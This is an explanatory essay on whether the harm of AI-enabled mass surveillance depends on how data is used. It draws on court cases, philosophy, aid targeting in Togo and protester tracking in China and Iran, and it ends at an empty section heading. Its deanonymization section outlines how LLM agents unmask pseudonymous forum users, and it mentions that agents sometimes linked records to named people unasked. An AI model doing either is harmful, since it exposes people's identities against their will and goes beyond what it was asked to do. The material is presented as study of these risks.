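# Does the harm of pervasive AI surveillance depend on how the information is used?

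## What pervasive AI surveillance is and what the question asks

Pervasive surveillance is the recording of most people's movements, messages or transactions by default, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. In targeted surveillance, an investigator first picks a person to watch. Much pervasive surveillance is a by-product of ordinary services. Phone companies log which mast a handset connects to, card issuers log purchases, and shopkeepers point cheap cameras at the street. Governments can demand such records by court order, and in the United States they can also buy some of them. The AI company Anthropic pointed out in a February 2026 statement that officials need no warrant to buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations.

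People disagree about what makes pervasive AI surveillance harmful. On the use view, the harm depends on what people do with the information, not on its collection. For example, a list of poor households can guide cash payments, and a similar list can guide the police. Critics reply that being watched is itself harmful, or that benign uses rarely stay benign. Polls do not settle what the public thinks. *The age of spying* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 81% of Americans were concerned about how companies used their data and 71% about how the government did. Both figures concern use, so they do not show whether the same people would mind the recording alone.

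### From a phone mast to a prison sentence

Information goes through five steps from sensor to decision. Collection is recording information about people, and storage is keeping it (where the difference doesn't matter, "collection" covers both). Inference is deriving new facts about a person, such as poverty, illness or political views, from stored information. Access happens when a person sees or learns the information. Use is a decision or action toward people based on the information, such as a payment, a visit, a fine or an arrest.

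The case of Timothy Carpenter, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2018, includes all five (FindLaw reproduces the judgment). A smartphone connects to nearby antennas several times a minute, and each connection generates a time-stamped record. This collection happens to everyone whose phone is switched on. The phone companies keep the records for their own purposes, such as finding weak spots in the network, and most keep them for up to five years.

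In 2011 police arrested four men over a string of robberies of Radio Shack and T-Mobile shops around Detroit. One confessed and gave the FBI some of his accomplices' phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for phone records, which required only "reasonable grounds" to think the records were relevant. For one of the accomplices, Timothy Carpenter, the phone companies handed over 12,898 location points covering 127 days. An FBI agent turned these into maps that placed his phone near four of the robberies, and prosecutors showed the maps to a jury. Obtaining the records was access, mapping them was inference, and presenting the maps at trial was use. Seven accomplices also testified against Carpenter, who was sentenced to more than 100 years in prison. The Supreme Court later held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records, reversed the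 appeal court's judgment and sent the case back.

The log could have supported many other inferences without any additional data. Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone’s location trail* lists a person's home, workplace, medical offices, houses of worship, and the friends whose phones move alongside their own.

The US Supreme Court case *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) concerned a search that began without a suspect. After a 2019 robbery in Virginia, police asked Google for data on every phone within 150 metres of a credit union during a one-hour window. Google's Location History service logged phones about every two minutes, to within roughly 20 metres, whereas the mast records had placed Carpenter only within a sector of an eighth of a square mile or more. Google produced anonymised data on 19 users, which officers narrowed to nine and then three.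 Google then named those three, including Okello Chatrie. Such requests grew from 982 in 2018 to more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved the data from its own servers to users' devices. It says it can no longer answer such requests, so the change blocked access regardless of how police would have used the data.

### What AI changes

For a long time, the need for labour limited mass surveillance. East Germany's secret police had to recruit and manage a great many informers. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post by an OpenAI researcher, puts their number at one percent of the population. *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, by the philosopher Peter Königs (2022), gives a figure nearer one citizen in thirty.

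Computers removed part of that burden well before language models arrived. In *AI and Spying*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, which reveals where you went and what you bought, from spying, which reveals what you said. Phones and payment cards automated surveillance, but spying still needed someone to listen to the recordings. A language model can summarise an hour-long meeting in a page or sort millions of conversations by topic, even months after they took place. An official could then ask, in one of Schneier's examples, who is planning to attend a political protest.

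By making information easier to analyze, AI also gives people more reason to collect and store it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued, in an essay that Yank-Jacobs discusses, that AI makes broader collection more attractive because somebody can finally use the results. A microphone in a café is hardly worth running if nobody has time to listen. An old archive also becomes more valuable once its owner can search it for answers to new questions.

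AI changes inference more than any other part of surveillance. Software can link records held by different companies that reveal little separately but together describe a person's life. It also sometimes finds information in a record that no expert knew was there. Yank-Jacobs gives the example of a 2018 system that estimated age, smoking and heart risk from a picture of the retina. A patient who agreed to an eye scan in 2010 could not have known what software would later be able to infer from the image.

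The effect on access is the opposite, because fewer people need to look at the data. Königs observes that officials see only a small share of what modern states collect, and expects that share to fall as the software improves. Whether a machine's reading should count as access is disputed. When no person needs to look, use can follow inference directly. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, lists a declined credit card application and a denial of bail among the outputs of automated decision systems. In Carpenter's case, an agent had to read the log before anyone could act on it, but in an automated system a person may lose a benefit without any official learning anything about them.

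It is hard to establish how far intelligence agencies have adopted AI surveillance. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, by the campaign group Privacy International, concludes that the agencies appear to use AI to make sense of vast quantities of public and private data, and that they do so almost entirely in secret. Published experiments provide firmer evidence.

### Naming anonymous writers

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models can identify the owners of pseudonymous accounts. They studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers already knew who they were. A model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, handles and web links. They then gave the summary to an AI agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.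 The agent named 226 of the 338 correctly (67%), got 25 wrong, and declined to guess in nearly all the other cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

A second test dispensed with open web search. It started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for their owners among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The method had four stages:

1. A model extracts identifying details from each person's text.
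2. A similarity search produces a shortlist of 100 candidates.
3. Stronger models reason about the shortlist and pick a match or abstain.
4. A confidence score decides which matches to report.

With the threshold set so that 99% of reported matches were right (the precision), the method correctly found 45.1% of all findable people (the recall). An older technique, adapted from one that had matched anonymised Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film site IMDb, found 0.1%. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning stage.

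These figures probably overstate how well the method works. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page have made little effort to hide, and every profile in the second test had a true match in the pool. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that the rate of false matches should carry over to harder cases better than the rate of successes. They also tested the agent on redacted interviews with scientists, published by Anthropic, which were closer to real conditions. It identified 9 of 33, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain of them.

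Later studies also found that AI can re-identify people in anonymised data, with varying success. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents recovered 79.2% of identities in the sparsest version of the Netflix problem, against 56.0% for a classical method. In other tests, the agents sometimes linked records to named people without being asked. Being in a larger group still offers some protection. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports an attempt to trace anonymised chatbot conversations to their authors. It succeeded at least once for 50–75% of users in a group of about 30, but for at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500.

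The clues were ordinary, and a patient investigator could have followed most of them. Lermen and colleagues say that the cost of doing so has fallen. This matters quite a lot for the use view, because the forum users became more exposed without any new collection of data. They had published their posts voluntarily, and for years the posts were safe because identifying a random stranger took more time than anyone thought it was worth.

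### Three claims that travel together

People who say "it all depends on how the data are used" may mean any of three things. The moral claim is that collection without harmful use harms no one. The causal claim is that the technology doesn't determine how the data will be used. The policy claim is that law should limit use rather than collection. The moral claim is the core of the use view, and people who accept it often accept the other two without examining them.

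Suppose two neighbours live in a city whose phone companies keep location logs for five years. The first thinks a log that nobody opens has hurt nobody, but she wants the companies to delete everything after a month because she does not trust whoever will be in government ten years from now. She accepts the moral claim that harm depends on use, but rejects the policy claim that the law should focus on use. The second neighbour rejects the moral claim because he feels that the logging already takes something from him. He still wants the law to focus on what officials may do with the logs, because he believes no phone network can run without logging.

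Königs holds a position close to the first neighbour's. He concludes, partly from a thought experiment about a perfectly benign state, that collecting information is not in itself a reason to object. He still worries about democracies expanding their capacity to watch people, because democracies can decay.

In its weak form, the causal claim is only that more than one use is possible, which is hard to deny. *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of software that guesses sexual orientation from photographs. In a 2018 study, such software was right about 80% of the time on dating-site pictures, against 60% for human judges, although critics attributed much of this accuracy to styling choices. With the same software, a society might accept what it learns without concern, a school might expel gay pupils, or everyone might agree to pretend not to know.

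A strong form of the causal claim is that the technology makes none of these outcomes more likely than the others. Müller objects that technologies always make some uses easier, and therefore more frequent. Someone could accept that all the harm occurs when the information is used and still oppose a camera network because they think such networks tend to lead to harmful use. The policy claim requires the strong form or something close to it, as well as limits on use that work in practice.

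### Harm, and wrong without harm

Whether the moral claim is plausible depends on what counts as harm. Harm has to include more than material loss, such as a fine, a lost job or a prison term. Those losses nearly always result from somebody's decision, so counting only them would make the claim close to true by definition. Fear harms the person who feels it. People are also harmed when they avoid a lawful meeting or a web search because they think someone may be watching; Schneier holds that people under constant surveillance conform and censor themselves. Loss of freedom is a harm too. *How to be free when the state is watching* (2025) ties it to the capture and storage of information as well as to access, and notes the unequal position of observer and observed.

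On this wider meaning, the moral claim faces a problem, because people can be afraid simply because they believe someone is recording them, even if nobody accesses or uses the information. A defender can answer that people fear some future use, so use still explains the harm indirectly. That is a fair reply, but the defender then has to accept that a record can do damage before anyone acts on it, and even if nobody ever does.

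A person can also wrong someone without harming them. To harm someone is to leave them worse off in some respect, while to wrong them is to violate a claim they have on you. Suppose a telephone engineer listens to a stranger's call out of curiosity, tells no one and soon forgets it. The stranger never finds out and is no worse off, yet most people would say the engineer did something to her that he had no right to do. Königs treats access roughly this way, as objectionable in itself.

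American law has a rough parallel. In Chatrie's case, the US Supreme Court held that police conduct a search when they acquire someone's location data, however little they take and whether or not the person proves a loss. The same reasoning would seem to apply to the other 18 users in Google's first batch, even if nothing further happened to them. The parallel is imperfect because a search can be lawful, and the Court left the appeal court to decide whether this one was. A defender of the use view can agree that the police needed a justification for looking at those 18 people's data, but still deny that looking harmed them.

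## The argument that use decides

Königs defends the moral claim carefully. He considers surveillance by established democracies, and begins by separating complaints about collection, access and use, which critics tend to treat as one. He asks whether the complaint about collection still holds when the other two do not apply.

### A perfectly benign state

He imagines a democracy that watches its citizens on a huge scale but meets two conditions. Its safeguards are so good that no employee can look at the data illicitly and no outsider can get hold of them. It also uses the data only to enforce laws justly and legitimately, and its checks and balances remove any risk that it will do something worse later. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

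1. If collecting data were objectionable in itself, it would still be objectionable in this state, which collects as much as any other.
2. Nothing about this state's surveillance is objectionable. Citizens get more security "without any obvious downsides" and ought to welcome it.
3. So collecting data is not objectionable in itself. Where it is objectionable in real states, that is because someone may see the data or misuse them.

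The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which Königs supports by intuition. He admits that even the benign state makes him uneasy. He thinks this is because no real surveillance system has met his conditions, so people have learned to distrust all of them and carry that distrust over to an imaginary case where it has no basis.

An obvious objection is that the citizens of this state have lost privacy, and privacy is valuable. Königs's answer draws on a long dispute about what privacy is. On the control account, which the philosopher Beate Rössler and others defend, something is private if you can control who gets access to it. On the access account, you keep your privacy until somebody actually gets the information. When a state stores everything and its officials read very little, people lose a great deal of privacy on the control account and hardly any on the access account.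 Königs thinks little depends on which definition is right, so he keeps both and calls them control privacy and access privacy. His benign state takes away control privacy, but he argues that people value control privacy because it protects them against prying and misuse, and that its value is unclear where neither can happen.

### The diary in the café

Kevin Macnish makes the best-known case for the access account in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World* (2018). He imagines leaving his diary in a coffee shop and returning half an hour later to find it closed on a stranger's table. She says she saw him leave without it and didn't open it, because she knows how intimate her own diary is. He had no control over the diary for that half hour, yet it would be odd to say that he had lost any privacy. Macnish argues that, in the same way, a government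 that stores emails without reading them has not invaded anyone's privacy.

Julie Inness, whom Macnish treats as the main defender of the control account, gives an example that supports the opposite conclusion. A woman notices a peeping Tom at her bedroom window and hides under the bed before he sees her. Inness thinks he has already invaded her privacy, because she has had to hide in a place that is supposed to be hers. Macnish answers that the man has intruded on a private space but has learned nothing about her, and that forcing her to hide is a different kind of wrong.

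Macnish thinks that losing control of information can do serious harm, sometimes more than a loss of privacy does, so he does not support the view that harm depends on use. To show this, he changes the diary story so that the owner is a public figure with damaging secrets. The stranger may or may not read the diary, and may or may not demand £100,000 to keep quiet.

| | She asks for nothing | She attempts blackmail |
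|---|---|---|
| **She has not read it** | No loss of privacy or security | Loss of security only |
| **She has read it** | Loss of privacy only | Loss of both |

In the top right-hand case, the stranger has read nothing, but she sees the owner's face and pretends to have read the diary. He can't tell that she is bluffing, so he is as frightened as if she had read every page. Macnish judges this worse for him than the case in which she reads the diary, hands it back and never mentions it.

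A defender of the use view can say that blackmail is a use. It is an action, but the stranger has learned nothing from the diary and is exploiting the fact that she had it. Macnish adds a point about risk from the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. In any risky decision, one can ask who decides, who gains and who is harmed if it goes badly. While the diary is in its owner's bag, he is all three. Once the stranger has it, she decides what happens to it and would keep any money a newspaper paid for it, while he would be harmed. Wolff compares this arrangement to bankers gambling with other people's money before the 2008 crash. On Macnish's account, a secretive state is in the same position as the stranger once it has collected its citizens' data, even before any official has opened a file.

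### What the thought experiment removes

Königs and Macnish disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. Both regard mass collection by real governments as a serious matter, and both explain this largely by what may follow from it. A little notation shows how far the thought experiment can go. For one person's record, the expected harm is roughly

$$H = c + p_a h_a + p_u h_u$$

Here *c* is whatever harm collection does by itself, *p<sub>a</sub>* is the chance that someone looks at the record, and *h<sub>a</sub>* is the harm of their looking. The last term covers the chance and harm of bad use in the same way. In Königs's benign state, both probabilities are zero, so only *c* remains, and his intuition is that *c* is zero too.

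Even if he is right about that, the other two terms remain in every actual state, and they can be large. Suppose a database covers 50 million people and has a one percent chance each year of leaking in full. Building it then exposes half a million people a year on average, though in most years nothing leaks. The only way to eliminate that risk is not to have the database. Leaks of this size do happen. Königs mentions security breaches that exposed the data of 50 million Turks and 223 million Brazilians.

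If a drunk driver could not crash, there would seem to be nothing wrong with his driving home, so alcohol in a driver's blood is not bad in itself. Yet nobody concludes that the law should wait for drunk drivers to crash. Similarly, if the intuition about the benign state is sound, collecting data does harm through the risk of misuse. It does not follow that collection in Detroit or London is harmless until someone misuses the data, and Königs doesn't think so. He writes that in normal circumstances the risk is "reason enough to be concerned about the mass collection of data". People who cite the thought experiment to support an actual programme leave out its assumption that there is no risk of misuse.

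Philosophers disagree about whether putting someone at risk harms them if the bad outcome never arrives. Those who think it does will say that collection harms people today. Others will say that collection is a bad risk taken on people's behalf, which may be just as good a reason to forbid it.

The intuition is also weaker than it looks, partly because the benign state makes its citizens safer. A reader deciding whether to welcome it could easily overlook a small objection to collection when the gain in security is large. A cleaner test would be a state that records everyone's movements, locks the archive and never opens it. Some people would object only to the wasted money. Others would ask what right the state had to make the archive at all, and their complaint does not seem to be about risk.

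Königs's view that access is objectionable in itself raises another difficulty. He imagines perfectly virtuous government agents, cut off from society, who read your letters but could never pass anything on. He thinks they would still harm you, and points out that fear of misuse doesn't fully explain why people feel exposed or humiliated when their secrets come out. This is plausible, but he explains away his own unease about collection as a habit learned from bad governments. A critic could explain embarrassment the same way, since people who learn our secrets can usually do something with them. Alternatively, one could take both feelings seriously. Königs concedes that his case here rests on intuition and that critics may challenge it from either side.

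Königs's view of access also means that the benign state is not quite free of objection by his own standards. The first condition rules out illicit looking, but convicting a burglar normally requires an official to look at the evidence lawfully. Königs would have to say either that this looking is objectionable in itself but justified, or that software does all of it and a machine's reading is not access. Either way, he does not hold the pure use view, because he thinks the harm depends on access or use.

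Finally, Königs stipulates that there is no risk, but he says less about whether the citizens know it. He writes that losing control would be unproblematic if we could "rest assured" that nothing bad will happen to the data. Without that assurance, citizens may still be afraid, like the owner of the diary before the stranger explains herself. Real intelligence agencies work in secret, so they can't easily reassure anybody. And philosophers who object to domination would scrutinize the checks and balances, because on their view a good ruler whom nobody can stop is still a problem.

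### Surveillance for good ends

A few writers go further than Königs and recommend surveillance. Königs cites the philosopher J. S. Taylor, who argued in 2005 that the state should watch all its citizens everywhere and at all times, on the ground that the police may already seek out information about past events. More often, the case for surveillance rests on its benefits. Stuart Armstrong's *Enlightened surveillance?* (2013), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, lists benefits that could come from a world in which governments, companies and neighbours can see into everyone's bedroom. These include less crime and smaller police forces. States that could see each other's weapons might keep fewer of them, and epidemiologists could spot an outbreak as it began. Officials would find it harder to take bribes if the public watched them too, and people would no longer need passwords.

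Armstrong did not say how to get these benefits without the drawbacks, and when readers protested he denied that he was advocating total surveillance. He argued that people will accept it piece by piece because each piece is useful, so its opponents should understand the attractions. One reader replied that villages had already tried something similar. Villagers could see everything their neighbours did, the reader wrote, but this didn't reduce crime. They treated more things as crimes, such as sexual and religious transgressions, and people gained their freedom only with the anonymity of cities. Armstrong answered that villagers share one set of values and care what their neighbours do, while people in cities mostly don't, so we can't infer from villages how a transparent city would behave. That seems right as far as it goes, but the reader's point was also about power, because the people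 who hold power in a village decide what the watching is for.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a more urgent reason for surveillance. He worries that some future invention will make mass destruction easy, as it would be if anyone could build a nuclear bomb out of glass, metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, so the police would have to detect each of them during the preparations.

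Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. Software interprets the recordings as they come in and forwards anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both software and people monitor the officials. Bostrom calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, covering everybody would take less than one percent of world GDP. He expects that the system would then save money, because it could nearly eliminate many ordinary crimes.

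Bostrom's argument does not require collection to be harmless. He grants that such a system could help despots survive a rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose itself on everybody else, and make people guarded and conventional. He weighs these harms against the possible ruin of civilisation but does not say which outweighs the other. Building the system now and leaving it switched off until an emergency would, he says, bring on some of the harms early, above all a greater chance of oppression, and he calls it a system for "turnkey totalitarianism". This is hard to reconcile with the use view, since a system on standby is not yet being used on anyone. He hopes that good design could lower the risk, for example by requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate. He also suggests that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a worse one begun in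 a panic.

Bostrom's argument supports a narrower use of surveillance than the freedom tag suggests. Preventing catastrophe is a reason to suppress acts that nearly everyone strongly condemns, such as preparing a plague, but not to catch people who smoke cannabis or park illegally, even though the freedom tag's cameras would record them too.

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy*, by the pseudonymous Vaniver, argues that the fight over collection is nearly lost, because fear of terrorism will bring in mass surveillance and lesser uses will follow. People can still choose how to respond to facts that used to be hidden. Vaniver distinguishes acceptance, purging and pretended ignorance, and thinks each is right in some cases. Acceptance suits sexual orientation, because when others know who is gay, fewer people pursue someone who could never be interested in them. Vaniver would also welcome some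 purging, sinister as the word sounds, such as a subway system using face recognition to ban its most antisocial riders. Anti-discrimination law demands pretended ignorance from employers, who can easily see an applicant's race but must decide as if they couldn't. Data scientists sometimes have to work to maintain that ignorance, because several innocent facts can together act as a proxy for race.

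However, people whose secrets are exposed can't choose how others respond. Vaniver notes that exposure is much more dangerous for gay people in some other countries, and the essay ends by suggesting that readers start behaving as if someone were watching them. That advice makes sense only if exposure harms people before anyone decides how to respond.

### Enforcing every law

If the harm depends on use, we need to know which uses are bad. Abuse is an easy case, such as when an official stalks his former wife or a government hunts down its critics. The philosopher Rosalie Waelen, in *Computer vision, surveillance, and social control* (2023), distinguishes abuse from over-enforcement, where the state enforces its own laws against every violation. For example, it might fine someone caught on camera jaywalking across an empty street. Waelen observes that most people dislike the idea but find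 it hard to explain why. Citizens of a democracy have in some sense agreed to its laws, so it is unclear why they should want the freedom to break them.

Edward Snowden, who in 2013 disclosed mass surveillance programmes run by the US National Security Agency and its allies, thought the automated enforcement of every law on pets or home businesses would be "intolerable". Königs quotes the remark with approval, and part of his reasoning concerns punishment. The political philosopher David Estlund has argued that a law which punished people by boiling them in oil would be illegitimate even if a parliament had passed it properly. Königs extends this argument to prison, which he considers so inhumane that many existing laws are illegitimate because they jail people for nonviolent offences. In his view, a state that catches more offenders under such laws does more wrong. His example is the US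 Drug Enforcement Administration, which used a vast AT&T database of phone records to pursue the war on drugs.

Königs also considers what follows if certain well-known theories of democracy are right. Philip Pettit, for example, holds that a state is legitimate insofar as it gives each citizen an equal share in popular control of the government, and virtually no state does. If a theory like this is right, the legitimacy of enforcing many ordinary laws is in doubt. This argument may prove too much, because it applies to enforcement by police officers on foot as well as by cameras. Königs accepts that surveillance is only a tool of enforcement, but he thinks it makes an old problem more pressing.

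A more modest argument about punishment doesn't require anyone to condemn prisons. Legislators often set penalties on the assumption that most offenders won't be caught. Suppose the police catch one speeding offence in a hundred and the fine is £200, so drivers pay an average of £2 per offence. If cameras catch every offence and the fine stays the same, the average rises to £200, a hundredfold increase that no parliament has voted for. Parliament can correct this by cutting the fine, but someone has to notice the problem and adjust the penalty for each type of offence.

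Over-enforcement also turns into abuse more easily than Waelen's distinction suggests. Moxie Marlinspike notes in *We Should All Have Something To Hide* (2013) that American federal law runs to some 27,000 pages of statutes and perhaps 10,000 regulations. For example, it is a federal crime to possess a lobster below a certain size, even if it was a gift from a friend. Nobody can be sure they have never broken one of these rules. A government that records everything but prosecutes only some people could therefore find a valid charge against almost anyone it dislikes. Each prosecution would be lawful, and a court that looked at one case at a time might see nothing wrong.

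On these arguments, the thought experiment assumes more than it first appears to. Its benign state enforces its laws "in a legitimate and just manner". By Königs's own standards, that condition excludes long sentences for drug possession as well as secret police, and perhaps much of the ordinary work of every existing democracy.

### Lawbreaking and reform

Marlinspike's further argument against perfect enforcement applies even if every punishment is mild and every official is honest. Minnesota legalised same-sex marriage in 2013, but until 2001 its sodomy laws had in effect made gay relationships a crime. Colorado and Washington had just legalised marijuana, which people there had been smoking illegally for decades. Marlinspike asks how voters in those states would have come to think these things were all right if the police had caught every offender since the 1850s. Few voters would have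 known a same-sex couple or anyone who used the drug. In his view, free speech would not have made up for this, because people's desires depend on what they have been able to see and try.

Schneier made the same argument in his book *Data and Goliath*, which he quotes in *Mass Surveillance Silences Minority Opinions* (2016). He describes how a practice slowly goes from illegal and not okay, to illegal and doubtful, to illegal and probably okay, and finally to legal. In the middle stages, some people must break the law and mostly get away with it. In *AI Surveillance and Social Progress* (2026), Schneier and Jon Penney apply this argument to AI. They expect systems that notice every infraction, tie it to a person's official record and fine them on the spot, like speed cameras for any conceivable rule. They argue that under such systems, the counterculture that once showed other people that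 morality could change would not dare to experiment, and social progress would become impossible.

"Impossible" is too strong. All three essays rely on the same two reforms, both of which succeeded, and nobody can test whether better policing would have prevented them in Minnesota. People can also learn that a practice is harmless from places that already allow it. Massachusetts had allowed same-sex marriage since 2004, so voters in Minnesota could look at the results there, though some place always has to go first. Vaniver and Armstrong both add that gay people gained acceptance partly because they became more visible, which seems to favour less privacy. But most people who came out chose when to do it and whom to tell, and many waited until the danger had shrunk. A camera that reported them to the police in 1960 would have made them visible without that choice, when the danger was greater.

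Loose enforcement has protected experiments, but it has also protected men who beat their wives and employers who cheat their workers. So the argument is strongest for acts whose wrongness is disputed and has little force against near-complete enforcement of laws on murder. But each generation is confident about some prohibitions that the next one drops. In 1950, very few legislators would have called sodomy a disputed crime.

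If Schneier and Penney are even partly right, the view that harm depends on use needs amending. It still technically holds, because enforcement is a use. But the harm comes from the completeness of the system and from what people never try because they expect to be caught, not from any single fine. A judge who reviewed each use separately would never find that harm.

The usual reply is that a bad law should be changed, and that hoping the police won't notice is a poor substitute. Vaniver wants criminal law to match what people do. Where everybody drives 20 miles an hour over the limit, universal vehicle tracking will work badly until the limit goes up. Armstrong expects surveillance to speed up reform, because it is hard to ban marijuana when recordings prove that most people smoke it. This is convincing for speeding, because full enforcement would penalize most voters as well as legislators,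 who would soon raise the limit.

The reply is much less convincing for a law that mainly affects a small and unpopular group. Complete enforcement of the sodomy laws in 1950 would not have hurt the majority, so they would have had no reason to repeal them, and the people who did have a reason would have been in prison. The reply also assumes that reformers already know which laws are bad, whereas much of Schneier's argument is that societies find out by tolerating lawbreaking. A reader of *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* objected that Vaniver's proposals would make government very efficient on the assumption that it always does what the public wants, and preferred to keep some inefficiency to slow it down when it doesn't.

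The law could let police use recordings only for the gravest crimes. A reader suggested a similar rule to Armstrong, under which courts might admit recordings only in cases such as murder and rape. Armstrong doubted that the rule would last, because sooner or later a defendant accused of something less serious would say he had been nowhere near the scene and beg the judge to play the recording.

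## How the same records have served both aid and repression

Real systems support the weak causal claim that one technology can serve more than one end. Governments have used phone data to find hungry villagers and to find protesters, within a few years of each other. American police have searched the same network of roadside cameras for stolen cars, immigrants and a woman who had had an abortion. In China, officials have used a single welfare benefit to relieve poverty and to monitor people they distrust.

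### Finding the poor in Togo

In April 2020, when lockdowns had stopped many people in Togo from working, the government launched Novissi, a programme that sent cash to people's phones. Togo had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not recorded wealth. Officials therefore began with informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé, whom they found in a voter register that listed occupations. The government then wanted to reach the poorest people in the country's 100 poorest cantons (its smallest administrative areas), but it had enough money for only 29% of those who registered there.

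In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they used phone records to choose aid recipients in Togo. The country's two phone companies supplied records of data use, mobile money payments, and calls and texts. For each call or text, the records listed both phone numbers, the time and the mast, but not names or content. Surveyors phoned 8,915 subscribers and asked about their households and possessions to estimate roughly how much each consumed per day. Software turned every subscriber's records into about a thousand statistics, such as how many people they called, how often they phoned at night and what share of their calls they made in each part of the country. A machine learning model learned which patterns went with poverty in the surveyed group, then estimated the wealth of all the networks' subscribers,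 more than five million people.

The government set the budget, the areas and the eligibility rule, and software applied it to each applicant. Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024), in *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, report that people who qualified received money immediately, while the rest got a text message saying they were not eligible at that time.

Aiken and colleagues mainly measured the exclusion error, which is the share of the poorest 29% whom a method leaves out.

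| Way of choosing recipients | Poorest 29% left out |
|---|---|
| Machine learning on phone records | 53% |
| Farm workers first | 59% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% |
| Lottery | 70% |
| Informal workers, Novissi's original rule | 78% |

The gain is modest. Out of every 100 of the poorest people, 47 would be paid under the phone method, compared with 39 under a rule based on prefectures and 30 under a lottery. In a simulated national programme, choosing people by their phone records did slightly worse than paying farm workers first. A good household questionnaire would have done better than both, but Togo had no time to visit everyone during a pandemic.

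Many poor people were never assessed by the model because they had not registered. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded. If these steps were independent of the model's errors, roughly one in seven of the poorest people would have received aid. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, but in rural areas only 33% of women had a phone, compared with 71% of men.

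*Estimating Impact with Surveys versus Digital Traces* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues) reports a randomised trial in which giving people money improved their food security and mental health. Surveys showed these improvements, but estimates from the recipients' phone records did not show similar effects. The records could be used to rank people by poverty, but not to measure reliably whether their lives had improved.

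The method has since spread. According to J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data*, the charity GiveDirectly, which had funded the rural payments in Togo, ran a 2025 pilot in Malawi that reached 12,800 households and cut the time to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half. GiveDirectly also paid 22,000 households in southern Bangladesh. There, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) tested ways of identifying poor households against detailed surveys of what people consumed, as reported in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. Phone records identified 32% of the poorest fifth of households, compared with 26% for a meeting of neighbours and 52% for a household questionnaire. Questionnaires are expensive, though, so phone records can do more good when a programme must screen many people on a small budget. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues estimate that this is true of up to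 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

Even a helpful use of the data can expose people. Kahn and colleagues asked 32 people in rural Togo about the privacy of phone records. The villagers talked mainly about shame, jealousy and their own autonomy, whereas experts on data and development usually worry about surveillance and concentrated power. Neighbours can envy a family that seems to be doing slightly better, and poverty carries a stigma. The villagers' lack of concern about the state is hard to interpret, because in early interviews many people did not know what the phone companies recorded, and the researchers had to design pictures to explain it.

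### Finding protesters in Beijing and Iran

On a Sunday night in late November 2022, hundreds of people gathered by Beijing's Liangma River to protest against Covid lockdowns. The following Wednesday, a police officer phoned one of them. *Chinese police are using cellphone data to track down protesters* (Gan and Xiong) describes a recording of the call, which CNN heard. When the protester denied having been at the river, the officer asked, "Then why did your cellphone number show up there?" The officer then told the protester to report to a police station, answer questions and sign a written record. Another protester, who had kept her phone in airplane mode, had not heard from the police by Thursday.

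The police could have got this information by asking phone companies which handsets had connected to the masts near the river. In *China fights lockdown protests by targeting smartphones* (Yang, 2022), Lokman Tsui of Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, called that method "fairly easy". If the police used this method, they relied on the same data as Novissi: a phone number, a mast and a time. Chinese law requires people to register their phones under their real name and national identification number, so a phone number can be used to identify a person. But the source of the data is uncertain. A lawyer advising protesters suggested in an AFP report carried by Mizzima that it might have come from scanners at the site or the health codes that people scanned during the pandemic.

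The lawyer told Yang that people who had only stopped briefly at a protest also got calls. Tsui said that mast records can be imprecise and produce errors, but that they suit police who want to intimidate protesters and do not need a conviction. Most of those summoned faced no charges at that point, but police had warned them not to join similar protests again.

Iran's government used phone data and face recognition to track down protesters after protests began in late December 2025. The Irish Times' *Iran turns to digital surveillance tools to track down protesters* (2026) describes text messages telling people that the authorities had noted their presence at illegal gatherings, most likely from their phones' location data. Officials later detained suspected protesters and questioned them for hours. Some people who had posted about politics lost their mobile service or had trouble with their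 banks. Iranians also described cases in which the software or the location data had pointed to the wrong person.

These cases support the weak causal claim. Phone mast logs were used in Togo to find people who needed money and in Beijing to find people at a demonstration, but either set of logs could have served the other purpose. The uses differed because of who held power and what they wanted.

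The strong claim that the technology makes neither use more likely fits these cases less well. Estimating poverty took a survey of thousands of people, a thousand statistics per subscriber and a model that still missed about half of the poorest people, whereas finding who was near the river took at most one query. Mistakes also matter less to the police. If Novissi wrongly rejects a family, the family goes without money for food and the programme fails at its purpose, but a passer-by whom an officer phones by mistake may well stay away from the next protest, which still suits the police. Crude records are therefore more useful for intimidating protesters than for distributing aid, although a government needs better evidence to convict a protest's organisers.

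### Number-plate cameras in the United States

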